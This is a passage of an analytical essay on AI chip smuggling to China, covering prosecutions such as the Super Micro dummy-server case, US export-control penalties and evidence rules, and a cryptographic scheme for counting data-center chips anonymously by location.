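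The public evidence against Lui is mostly financial. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Earthmade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally move servers and have no obvious reason to buy them, so a bank could have noticed the problem without any information about the chips.

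In one order, Lui bought 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, and a packing list placed them in Kuala Lumpur. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official soon afterward that all 27 had gone to China. On its own, the packing list would have made the export look lawful. If prosecutors have described the email accurately, someone in the Malaysian government was told about the diversion long before the arrest.

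An honest count at the declared customer would have found none of the 27 servers, so an aggregate proof would have been enough to reveal a loss on this order. But nobody was obliged to provide one. Exports to Malaysia needed no license, so there was no license condition to enforce, and a customer that existed only on Lui's paperwork was unlikely to answer BIS's questions honestly. Timed location checks have the same difficulty. If the servers never ran in Malaysia, BIS would have received no signal, and it would have had to know that 216 particular chips (27 servers of eight, the usual number) were overdue, which would have required a sale list that extended beyond the reseller.

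### Super Micro and the dummy servers

The Super Micro case is the best test of what identification can do, because in this case people checked serial numbers. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the three had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, as if for itself, and that a shipping company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

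The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged, told the AP that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it was cooperating. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* relays reports that the buyer was in Thailand and the servers ended up with Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

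The Justice Department's announcement does not explain what first alerted investigators. The short-seller Hindenburg Research had publicly accused Super Micro of extensive sanctions evasion in 2024, according to The Stack, which the company vehemently denied. No public document connects that accusation to the criminal case.

Super Micro's own compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. According to prosecutors, the inspectors saw non-working replicas because the real servers had already gone to China. A CNN report on the indictment, carried by KEYT, describes one auditor who was away enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the staged machines.

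The Commerce Department arranged its own check for December. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies it as a post-shipment verification, in which officials visit a buyer to check that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the boxes and the dummies. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December 2025 and reports that Sun answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

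The dummies clearly got through the August audit. It is less certain that they also fooled the Commerce inspectors, because prosecutors call the December staging an attempt and had an indictment three months later.

In August, the count of boxes was correct, but the boxes were full of junk. Matching serial numbers to a sale list would also have missed this, as long as the stickers showed the right numbers. The case therefore gives little reason to prefer lists over totals, but it shows that either kind of evidence has to come from a working chip.

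An inspector who chose ten boxes at random and asked to see each machine start up would have exposed the dummy servers, because none would have. Reading stored serial numbers remotely would have been a weaker safeguard, because the buyer could have faked them.

Device keys would have been harder to get around, since a replica has none. The buyer could have forwarded each request to the real server in China, but a timed location check would have caught the delay. A proof of the total number of chips would have detected the diversion about as well, provided that it counted each chip once and covered the chips' location. The buyer needed to show roughly 16,900 chips (2,107 servers of eight) and could have produced signatures from very few of them.

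If some of the missing servers later turned up in Hong Kong, investigators with a list of the missing chips could tie them to this buyer. With only a total, they would know that chips were missing but not whose. A list would also catch a buyer who borrowed real servers from another company for the day of the inspection. The borrowed machines would pass as genuine chips in the right country, but their keys would belong to someone else's purchase. Scoped pseudonyms could catch this too, if the lender had to report its own chips in the same period.

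Neither method deals well with a buyer who says the servers are still in their boxes, as this one could have, since it was supposedly keeping them in a warehouse. A regulator would have to treat a long gap in reports as a reason to visit, then insist on powering up some of the machines. With monthly reporting, the servers that left by mid-May 2025 would have missed their June reports, two months before the audit and half a year before the Commerce check, though it is unclear whether anyone would have acted on that.

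In a related case involving newer hardware, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Blackwell-generation B300 chips entered China, EconoTimes reports. Blackwell chips can already attest under Nvidia's monitoring service. An honest total of 56 remaining servers would have exposed the loss.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company and former Nvidia partner. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Companies on the list need a license to receive US technology and will usually be refused one. The listing is an administrative restriction, not a finding of guilt. The company says it complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

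BIS did not have to show that any chip had reached China to list Megaspeed. Its filing cited a "significant risk" that the listed firms were or could become involved in diversion, as Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The same list included six other companies, which a Commerce official described as linked to Megaspeed. Eastland and Diaz identify one as an Alibaba unit, and Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

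The Megaspeed inquiry began when Commerce officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024 while monitoring for chip diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list the next month. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), a weak source that summarizes a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, adds that BIS agents and Singaporean police made an on-site check in June 2025 and interviewed the chief executive, after which the Justice Department took the lead on a criminal investigation.

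The listing came seventeen months after that visit. Senators and some officials had pressed for action well before the listing, which finally came amid a public scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Officials could have listed the company on suspicion at any time, so the delay may have been due more to politics than to missing evidence about chips.

A location check would have suited Megaspeed better than the other cases, because the company ran chips for customers. Comparing signed replies from its servers with Nvidia's sales records might have shown early on whether the hardware was still in Southeast Asia. It would not have shown who really owned the company, which Eastland and Diaz say investigators were also trying to determine.

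### Sellers, forwarders and whistleblowers

A seller's suspicion has stopped at least one order before any chips moved. According to Justice Department allegations against three people named Zheng, Kelly and English, someone at a server maker noticed that nobody from the supposed Thai customer was copied on the emails and that Zheng's company was based in China. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the October 2023 order was never completed, the department says. A proof about chips in the field would have come too late to help.

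Export filings have produced leads as well. In a complaint against two Chinese nationals over the company ALX Solutions, the Justice Department relied on a December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones, which had gone to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. These recipients were suspicious because a forwarder rarely has a use for thousands of GPUs. A government that already collects every export filing can search for such recipients without requesting more data.

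Smugglers can copy the paperwork of legitimate trade, and people with inside knowledge are often the ones who recognize the fraud. In Operation Gatekeeper, they were a logistics company's representative and an employee who said he wanted neither money nor leniency. Few insiders would take the risk of reporting without a reward, and in May 2026 the Senate passed a whistleblower bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, to encourage more of them to come forward. As introduced in 2025, the bill would set up a program at BIS to take reports of export violations and pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected as a result.

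The bill would probably help most against schemes that pass through large companies, which have the money to pay large settlements. A warehouse worker who reports a server maker could hope for a share of one, but a worker who reports a shell company in Kuala Lumpur may find nothing to collect. Tips also depend on luck. With a per-chip record, BIS could test a tip, for instance by checking whether the chips a worker says have left a building have stopped responding.

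### How many chips

Nobody knows how many AI chips reach China illegally. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did so in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in the previous three months.

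The dollar values in the prosecutions give a rough chip count to compare with the estimates of total smuggling. Lui's 27 servers cost about $280,000 each, or some $35,000 per chip. Hsu's $50 million, Lui's $300 million and the $510 million in the Super Micro case add up to $860 million, or about 24,000 chips at that price. If the whole $2.5 billion in Super Micro orders went to China, which prosecutors have not claimed, the total would be about 80,000. The *Financial Times* figure would come to some 29,000 chips in a single quarter. Chip prices vary a lot by model, so these numbers could easily be off by half. Even so, the known cases seem to account for a minority of the smuggling if the central estimate is roughly right, though they would exceed the total if the low estimate is right.

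Nvidia has long played the problem down. Gizmodo reported that in December 2025, the month in which Sun allegedly used the hair dryer, the company called reports of such smuggling schemes "far-fetched". According to Maruccia, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told reporters that the company's controls track all GPU transactions, even secondhand sales, and that data centers are too large and complex to build easily from smuggled parts. By October 2026 Nvidia was calling smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically", in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

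The technical argument has some force because Nvidia gives diverted systems no support or repairs, and a buyer who spends hundreds of millions of dollars will want both. This makes smuggled chips less valuable to their buyers, but it isn't evidence of how many there are. The claim to track all transactions seems inconsistent with Hsu's $160 million scheme. It also isn't obvious that smuggling loses money. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced one Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips. Some people would accept that risk for a share of these sums.

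The table sets out the main cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Status | Earliest known lead | Evidence of a link to China | Serial numbers and labels | Would a count or location check have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper: Hsu | Guilty plea, October 2025 | Agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta | Shipping records, wire transfers | No known role | Only if someone had noticed that new chips never reported |
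| Gatekeeper: Gong and Yuan | Charged; both pleaded not guilty | Logistics company's account of pallets | Export filings, undercover agent, group chat, cooperating employee | Workers covered the originals; agents could not identify 23 baseboards | As for Hsu; stored serial numbers could have helped tracing |
| Florida: Ho and others | Indictment, November 2025 | Unclear | Front company, wire transfers, false contracts | No known role | Unlikely for the 400 A100s |
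| Super Micro | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang a fugitive | Unclear | Order records, encrypted messages, camera footage | Sun allegedly moved stickers to dummy servers | Yes, either one, if working chips had to sign |
| Lui | Indictment, September 2026 | Unclear | Bank records, packing list, email to a Malaysian official | No known role | Yes, if the declared customer had to answer |
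| Megaspeed | Blacklisted; under criminal investigation; denies wrongdoing | Commerce's monitoring, 2024 | Nvidia's sales records and a site visit; no public finding that chips reached China | None disclosed | Yes for location, no for ownership |

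## Does a prosecutor need to show which chips were diverted?

Prosecutors usually don't need to show which chips were diverted. To convict someone of breaking US export controls, they have to prove that the goods were a controlled type and that the defendant willfully broke the rules in dealing with them. Invoices, messages and witnesses can prove both without serial numbers. Chip identity matters more when the government wants to confiscate a particular chip, or when a chip turns up in the wrong country and nobody knows who sent it there.

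The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). *Penalties*, the section of the U.S. Code that sets out its sanctions, makes it unlawful to violate an export rule, order or license, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause someone else to do so. The government can choose among several sanctions, which require very different amounts of proof.

| Sanction | What the government must show | Standard of proof | Maximum |
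|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | A willful violation, attempt or conspiracy | Beyond reasonable doubt | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Criminal forfeiture | A conviction, and a link between the property and the crime | For the link, more likely than not | The goods, the proceeds and property used in the crime |
| Civil penalty | A violation, usually without proof of intent | More likely than not | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater; loss of licenses |
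| Denial order after a conviction | A conviction for one of the listed crimes | Nothing further | 10 years without the right to export |
| Temporary denial order | An imminent violation | BIS's own judgment of the evidence | Usually 180 days, renewable |
| Entity List | Involvement in activities against US interests, or a significant risk of it | Reasonable cause, from specific facts | A license requirement with no end date |

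Congress set the fixed part of the civil maximum at $300,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 by January 2025 (Thompson Hine, *Department of Commerce Adjusts Levels of Civil Monetary Penalties for 2025*, 2025). The amount normally rises every year, but a government shutdown delayed the October 2025 price data, so agencies kept the old figures for 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*).

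### Proving a crime

In export cases, courts have generally taken "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, even if he could not have named the regulation. Signed replies from a chip can show where it is but not what anybody knew, so prosecutors rely heavily on messages and insiders. Fox, the BIS agent who swore the complaint against Yuan in Operation Gatekeeper, alleges that Yuan agreed to stop his inspectors from mentioning that the goods were going to China. Yuan also allegedly told an employee not to put fake labels on another batch because they might look suspicious. Fox identifies the goods by model and export classification, and says nobody in the alleged conspiracy had a license or had applied for one.

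The charge against Yuan is conspiracy, so prosecutors do not have to prove that any chip reached China. Agents already held the New Jersey chips when his employees came to inspect them.

Prosecutors charged Gong under the smuggling laws instead. These cover anyone who knowingly exports goods illegally, or who buys, hides or transports goods knowing that someone intends to export them illegally. In the affidavit against Gong, by another BIS agent, a worker who relabeled boxes for him said Gong never explained the purpose. The worker said he suspected that "it was not a good thing" and had seen videos about the export restrictions. Gong could get 10 years in prison and Yuan 20, according to the Justice Department. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Lui is charged with smuggling, conspiracy to violate ECRA and conspiracy to launder money.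 The laundering count concerns the payments.

Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that officials believe the Thai buyer in the Super Micro case lacked the 100 megawatts of data center space it would have needed for its servers. If they are right, prosecutors could argue, without identifying any server, that the declared use was false. Nvidia denies that a startup's growth plan is a red flag.

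The model of a chip matters because prosecutors must prove that the goods needed a license. In Gatekeeper, BIS could not tell the part or model of 23 baseboards from their altered labels, which would be a problem at trial until someone powered up the boards to identify them. A property proof that each board carried genuine H200s would solve this problem without a serial number.

Per-chip evidence can also help rebut a defense. Suppose a reseller claims that his servers reached the customer in Malaysia and that someone else moved them afterwards. Finding the servers' chips in Shenzhen would not refute this, since they could have passed through Malaysia first. A signed reply from one of those chips in Shenzhen, ten days after it left California, would make his story much harder to believe.

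Juries have had little chance to consider any of this. In June 2026 a Houston judge delayed the trial in an Nvidia smuggling case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He had wanted prosecutors to hand over White House communications about China policy, but dropped the demand. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, EconoTimes reports.

### Civil penalties

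The government does not generally have to prove intent to impose a civil penalty. The Commerce Department must offer a hearing and then show that a violation was more likely than not. But under the U.S. Code, a person who buys, stores, transports or uses an item that somebody else exported illegally breaks the law only if they know about the violation. A data center that unwittingly bought diverted servers would not be liable under that provision.

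The maximum penalty depends on the chips' value, so an invoice is enough to calculate it. The maximum is twice the transaction's value once the transaction is worth more than about $187,000, which is less than the price of one eight-chip H100 server. Below that, it is $374,474. An order like Lui's, worth $7.6 million for 27 servers, would have a maximum penalty of about $15 million if BIS treated it as a single transaction.

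Companies often settle for much less than the maximum penalty. Exyte, which builds chip factories, paid $1.5 million in 2026 against a statutory maximum of over $5 million, partly because it had reported itself, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). When a company reports itself, most of the evidence comes from its own records.

### Denial orders and the Entity List

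After a conviction, Commerce can bar a person from exporting for up to 10 years and extend the bar to related people and companies. The qualifying crimes include smuggling and lying to a federal agency. Someone convicted only of lying about chips could therefore lose the right to export without proof that any chip moved. BIS can also issue a temporary denial order to prevent an imminent violation without waiting for a trial.

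Adding a company to the Entity List requires the least evidence. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) sets the test as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The test, which was the same in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), concerns only the company. Under BIS's text of the rule, the license requirement applies when a listed company is a party to a transaction, or when a party uses a listed address with a high risk of diversion.

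The Megaspeed investigation shows that suspected export violations can be far from a criminal case. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments announced no charges against the company or its chief executive. The statement did cite 17 defendants in six other semiconductor investigations or prosecutions under the administration.

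An unexplained shortfall in a proven total would arguably be the kind of specific fact the test requires. If a Malaysian operator could account for only 9,000 of its 10,000 chips and would not say why, BIS would have a fairly good basis for a listing without knowing which 1,000 were missing. The low standard also means that BIS can list an innocent company on thin evidence. Per-chip records may therefore be more useful to the company than to BIS, because the company could use them to show that each chip under suspicion is still in its rack.

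### Forfeiture of the chips

A person convicted under ECRA forfeits the proceeds of the crime, the property he used to commit it and any item he exported or meant to export illegally. Identifying individual chips hardly matters when the penalty is money. Hsu's company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain, according to the Justice Department, and bank records can establish the gain. If the chips are in China, a court can usually take other property of the same value, and it needs the number of chips and their price to calculate that value.

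Taking a particular chip is harder, because the government has to connect that chip to the crime. ECRA borrows the procedures US courts use for drug forfeitures, but leaves out a presumption that helps prosecutors claim a drug dealer's unexplained property. Prosecutors therefore can't take a rack of H100s just because a convicted smuggler owned it. Other people may also claim the goods, including buyers who knew nothing of the crime. In Gatekeeper, a man who said he was a lawyer for the owner of the detained chips received BIS's detention notice.

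Agents who seize boxes from a warehouse can testify about where they found them and who was relabeling them. If the same H200s had spent six months in a data center among lawfully bought ones, testimony about where agents found them would not show which were smuggled. The government would need serial numbers or device keys, and a sale list that tied them to the smuggler's purchases. A property proof would show only that a chip was a genuine H200, which is also true of the lawful chips beside it. Scoped pseudonyms would fail too, because nobody can match them to the sale list.

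### Getting a chip's record into court

Before a jury sees a machine-generated record, the side offering it must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The judge must also decide that the rule against hearsay does not exclude the record and that any technical conclusion drawn from it is reliable. Even in a criminal trial, the judge needs to find only that the hearsay and reliability requirements are more likely met than not. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, recommended writing that standard into Rule 104 because courts had been applying it inconsistently.

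Prosecutors could probably authenticate an attestation log. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a witness do this by describing the process that produced the evidence and showing that it gives accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to do the same in a written certificate, with notice to the other side. An Nvidia engineer could certify how a chip signs its measurements, how the service checks the signature and how the log stores the result. The certificate would establish only that the log is authentic, so the defense could still dispute what prosecutors conclude from it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* studies how courts apply that rule in light of a law professor's call to abolish it.

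Hearsay is, roughly, a person's out-of-court statement that a party offers as true. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a location marker placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, because no person made the statement. A chip's timed, signed reply also comes from a machine, so it would probably get the same treatment, though no court appears to have ruled on one. The Advisory Committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI output because nobody can cross-examine a process.

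The sale list is different because people write it. Prosecutors would usually offer it as a business record, meaning one that an employee with knowledge of the sale made at the time as a regular part of the job. The company's record keeper can certify that it meets these conditions under Rule 902(11). The Advisory Committee describes recent prosecutions that failed to prove a person's tribal status because the records did not qualify. The Federal Defender's office blamed the Justice Department for those failures. For a server that passed through three companies, prosecutors may need a qualifying record from each one, and a shell company at the end of the chain is unlikely to supply it.

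Defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, which can exclude statements that people prepared mainly for a prosecution. This right should not exclude routine maintenance logs, but a summary that Nvidia's staff wrote for a BIS audit after suspicion had arisen would be easier to challenge.

Proving the chip's location takes more than a certificate. The log might show that a reply took 5 milliseconds, but the conclusion that the chip was within 500 kilometers of Kuala Lumpur is a technical opinion. An expert would have to explain network delay, key extraction and forwarded requests, and show that the method is reliable under Rule 702. The Advisory Committee has noted that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output through a certificate, without an expert.

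The committee's proposed Rule 707 would have closed the gap for machine-generated evidence in general. Many commenters found that too broad, so the committee's May 2026 redraft covers only AI, defined as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The redraft would ordinarily require an expert. In June a higher committee sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The redraft probably wouldn't cover a simple signature check, but it might cover software that estimates a chip's location from many measurements.

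### A zero-knowledge proof as an exhibit

A zero-knowledge proof is a block of data that a checking program accepts or rejects. A certificate could authenticate the program and its result, much as it would for an attestation log. An expert would then have to tell the jury exactly which statement the proof establishes, why nobody could feasibly forge it, and whether the software works as intended. The expert would also have to admit that the proof guarantees only that the calculation was done correctly. Whether the inputs are true depends on the chips and on whoever collected their replies.

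The Advisory Committee worries that flaws in AI output may be hard to detect inside a program. Zero-knowledge proofs raise a similar concern because they are designed to hide their inputs. If prosecutors relied on a third party's proof, the defense would want the underlying data to question the expert, and the government might not have it. A judge could reasonably exclude the proof or allow it with a warning. No court appears to have faced this question.

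Prosecutors are in a better position if the defendant made the proof. A party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent uses it, and the defendant would have little basis to object that it lacks the underlying data, which is its own. BIS can demand records under ECRA and issue subpoenas, although these are of little use against a foreign company with nothing in the United States. Zero-knowledge proofs may therefore appear in court mostly as defendants' claims that the government is trying to disprove.

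### What an unnamed chip leaves unproved

Suppose a court accepts a proof that one of the 10,000 chips sold to the Malaysian operator replied from near Hong Kong on 3 March 2027. The proof shows that a genuine, controlled chip was outside the country its license allowed on that date, but not which chip it was, so prosecutors can't match the chip to an invoice, a box or a flight. If a similar proof arrives in April, they can't tell whether it concerns the same chip or a second one, which matters when they count violations.

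The proof also doesn't establish who owned the chip when it moved, or when it moved. The operator bought the chip but could have sold it to another Malaysian firm or lost it to a thief. The chip was near Hong Kong on 3 March but could have arrived two years earlier, before the current managers joined. If it moved long enough ago, the time limit for prosecution, generally five years, would have passed.

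Per-chip evidence can show roughly when and where a chip was moved. If a particular chip last replied from Malaysia on 10 January and first replied from near Hong Kong on 3 March, it was moved between those dates, and investigators can search the freight records for those seven weeks. The chip's replies do not show who shipped it or whether that person knew the shipment was illegal. To prove either, prosecutors still need the kinds of evidence they have used so far, such as messages, payments and witnesses.

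A proof that doesn't identify the diverted chips could still start a case. A search warrant requires only probable cause, and evidence that narrows the suspected chips to one operator's might well help establish it. A proof about a pool of 50 operators would probably not justify a search of any one of them.

### Could a false total be an offense in itself?

An operator who reports a false quarterly total very probably breaks the law. The U.S. Code forbids any "false or misleading representation, statement, or certification" to the Commerce Department in an investigation or in a report that the export rules require. It also forbids concealing a material fact. A quarterly total fits these words, even if the operator sends it as a cryptographic proof, though no court has ruled on this.

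Prosecutors already bring charges for lying about goods. Sun's four counts include conspiracy to defraud the United States and obstruction of justice, and the indictment accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the staged inspection, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. In a different field, a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei in November 2026 of charges that included deceiving banks about its business in Iran, Frank (2026) reports in *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*. The jury acquitted the company of obstruction, and Huawei plans to appeal.

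A false total could also rest on a valid proof. An operator that had sold 100 chips to a smuggler might borrow 100 from a neighbor for the day of the count. The proof would correctly show that 10,000 genuine chips had replied from Malaysia, but the operator would be falsely implying that they were the chips on its license. Its lawyers could argue that the proof was literally true. That defense can defeat a perjury charge, but it should be weaker under ECRA, which also covers misleading statements. Commerce could remove most of the doubt by requiring a named officer to sign a statement of what the total covers and be accountable for it, with the proof as supporting evidence.

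Prosecutors could show that the total was false without identifying the missing chips. If the operator reported 10,000 chips and inspectors found 9,900 on the same day, the count would be enough. Identity would help if the evidence were a single chip found in Hong Kong. BIS could use a sale list to show that the operator had bought that chip. If the operator had bought 10,000 chips and claimed that all of them were in Malaysia, the one chip would disprove the claim. If it had claimed only 9,900 and listed 100 as awaiting repair, BIS would have to find out whether the chip was one of those 100.

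ECRA also treats every statement to Commerce as continuing in effect. A person who made one must tell Commerce in writing as soon as he has information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know that a material fact has changed. An operator that reports quarterly totals and discovers in January that 100 chips are missing therefore can't wait for the April report. If it did wait, prosecutors could use an internal email about the empty racks to prove the breach.

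The ban also covers statements made to Commerce indirectly, through another person. False data that an operator feeds into Nvidia's monitoring software would probably count if Nvidia passed the results to BIS in an audit. If Nvidia kept the results to itself, this provision would be much harder to apply.

Criminal liability requires willfulness, but a civil penalty for a false statement does not appear to, so an operator might in principle be penalized for an honest mistake, such as a software bug that counted some chips twice. BIS can consider culpability and cooperation when it sets the amount of the penalty. It would also be sensible for BIS to say in advance that it will not punish prompt corrections, because otherwise operators will have a reason to report as little as possible.

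All of this works best against people US authorities can reach. Chang is still a fugitive, and a director in Kuala Lumpur who signs a false total may never be tried in the United States. For a foreign operator without US staff or assets, the most likely punishment is addition to the Entity List, which BIS can impose without proving that anyone lied.

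## How could a data center prove compliance without naming its chips?

The Malaysian operator could prove to BIS that it still has 10,000 H100s in Malaysia without revealing which chips they are. Each chip would reply anonymously with a code that stays the same for one quarter, and a cryptographic proof would show how many different codes came in. Manufacturers have built the technique behind the anonymous replies, which dates from 2004, into millions of security chips, but nobody appears to have built or timed the whole system for AI chips. An outside auditor or a secure computer could produce the same total with less new engineering, as long as BIS trusts the auditor or the maker of the computer.

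### Before the first count

Nvidia, which designs the chips, would have to give each one a way to prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. Each chip generates a new secret number, which never leaves the chip, and requests a credential for it. Nvidia uses the chip's existing device key to check that the request comes from a real chip. It then issues the credential, which is a signature on the secret that Nvidia makes without seeing the secret. The chip can later prove that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential.

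Nvidia would also publish a commitment to the sale list, a short string that fixes the list's contents without revealing them. To make it, Nvidia writes an entry for each chip with its public key, model and license. It runs each entry through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that nobody can feasibly produce from different data. It then hashes the strings in pairs and repeats this with the results until one string is left, which takes 20 rounds for a million chips. Changing any entry would change the final string. A chip can prove that it is on the list with only the 20 hashes that connect its entry to the final string, and a zero-knowledge proof can hide which 20 they are.

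Getting the list right would be harder than publishing it, because server makers and distributors would have to report their sales before Nvidia could match chips to licenses.

### One quarterly count

The count for the first quarter of 2027 might go like this:

1. BIS announces a label for the period, "2027-Q1", which every chip must use.
2. Each chip calculates its scoped pseudonym (its "code" from here on) from the label and its secret. It also creates a temporary key for the quarter and never releases the secret half.
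3. The chip and its server produce a zero-knowledge proof that the chip has a valid credential, that the sale list includes it as an H100 under this operator's license, and that the code comes from the same secret. The proof also covers the temporary key, so nobody can attach that key to another chip's proof.
4. A landmark server near Kuala Lumpur checks the proof and sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its temporary key, and the server times the reply.
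5. The landmark server signs a record of the code, model, license and country.
6. An aggregator, perhaps a company that BIS and the operators both accept, collects the records and calculates the totals.

The aggregator then has to prove its totals without handing over the codes. To show that no code appears twice, it sorts them in increasing order and proves that each is larger than the one before. The same proof shows that a landmark server signed every record and that the records add up to the stated chip and TPP totals for each country. BIS receives the proof and a single line, "Malaysia: 10,000 chips, 160 million TPP; elsewhere: none". Chips that never replied would be missing from these totals. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a review of how much computation such proofs need, reports that checking a proof of this general kind takes milliseconds to seconds. Nearly all the computation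 goes into generating the proof.

The timed reply has to be separate from the chip's own proof because the proof is slow to compute. Each millisecond of delay means the chip could be another 100 kilometers away, so a reply that included a one-second calculation would be useless for locating it. A single signature is much faster to compute.

Nvidia's existing attestation can't replace the timing because it covers a chip's firmware and configuration but not its location (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 2026). Timing gives only a rough location. A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds could be in Singapore, so a total for Malaysia alone needs several landmark servers and tighter time limits. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the Chip Security Act, claims that timing is accurate to about 50 miles.

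Avellar warns that operators could use private fiber lines to shorten the delay and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This could fool a server that compares replies with typical internet delays, but not one that uses the speed of light to limit the chip's distance. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply with a 5-millisecond round trip can't come from more than 750 kilometers away, which rules out Hong Kong.

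### Why each chip needs a code

Suppose the protocol has no codes and the operator has sold 100 of its 10,000 chips to a smuggler. The remaining 9,900 chips each reply once, and then 100 of them reply again. Each chip randomizes its credential for every reply so that nobody can link its replies, which makes the 100 extra replies look just like replies from other chips. The landmark servers record 10,000 valid replies, and the aggregator proves a total of 160 million TPP.

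With codes, a chip that replies twice sends the same code both times. The aggregator still has 10,000 replies but finds only 9,900 different codes, so it can prove at most 158.4 million TPP.

The code is a keyed function of the chip's secret, s, and the label for the period:

code = H(label)^s

H is a hash function that turns the label into an element of a mathematical group, and raising the element to the power s means combining s copies of it. As a small example, suppose the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, and H gives 4 for the first quarter and 3 for the second.

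| | Secret | First-quarter code | Second-quarter code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 5 | 4^5 = 1,024, remainder 12 | 3^5 = 243, remainder 13 |
| Chip B | 7 | 4^7 = 16,384, remainder 8 | 3^7 = 2,187, remainder 2 |

Chip A produces the code 12 every time a server asks during the first quarter. In the second quarter the codes are 13 and 2, and an observer without the secrets can't easily tell which belongs to the chip that produced 12. With numbers this small the observer could try every possible secret, but real secrets are about 256 bits long, which rules that out.

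Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, in *One TPM to Bind Them All*, use this formula but put a 1 in front of the label to keep the codes separate from values the device uses when it enrolls. They argue that an attacker who controls n devices can produce at most n different codes for one label, provided the issuer of the credentials is honest. So an operator can't use stolen keys to count more chips than it stole keys from. Nobody can forge a reply that matches an honest device's code, so a rival couldn't make the operator's chips look like duplicates. Nobody, even the issuer, can link an honest device's replies under different labels.

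This works as a count only if BIS chooses the label. In the original schemes the device's owner can choose it and so decide which replies others can link, a feature that *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008) lists as "user-controlled traceability". An operator who chose the labels could use both "2027-Q1" and "Q1-2027" and get two codes from every chip. Nvidia would also have to issue only one credential per chip, since a second credential for a new secret would give the chip a second code.

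The length of the period determines how long anyone could follow a chip by its code. Changing the label daily would prevent tracking from one day to the next, whereas the code would effectively be a permanent serial number if the label never changed.

### Who learns what

| | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
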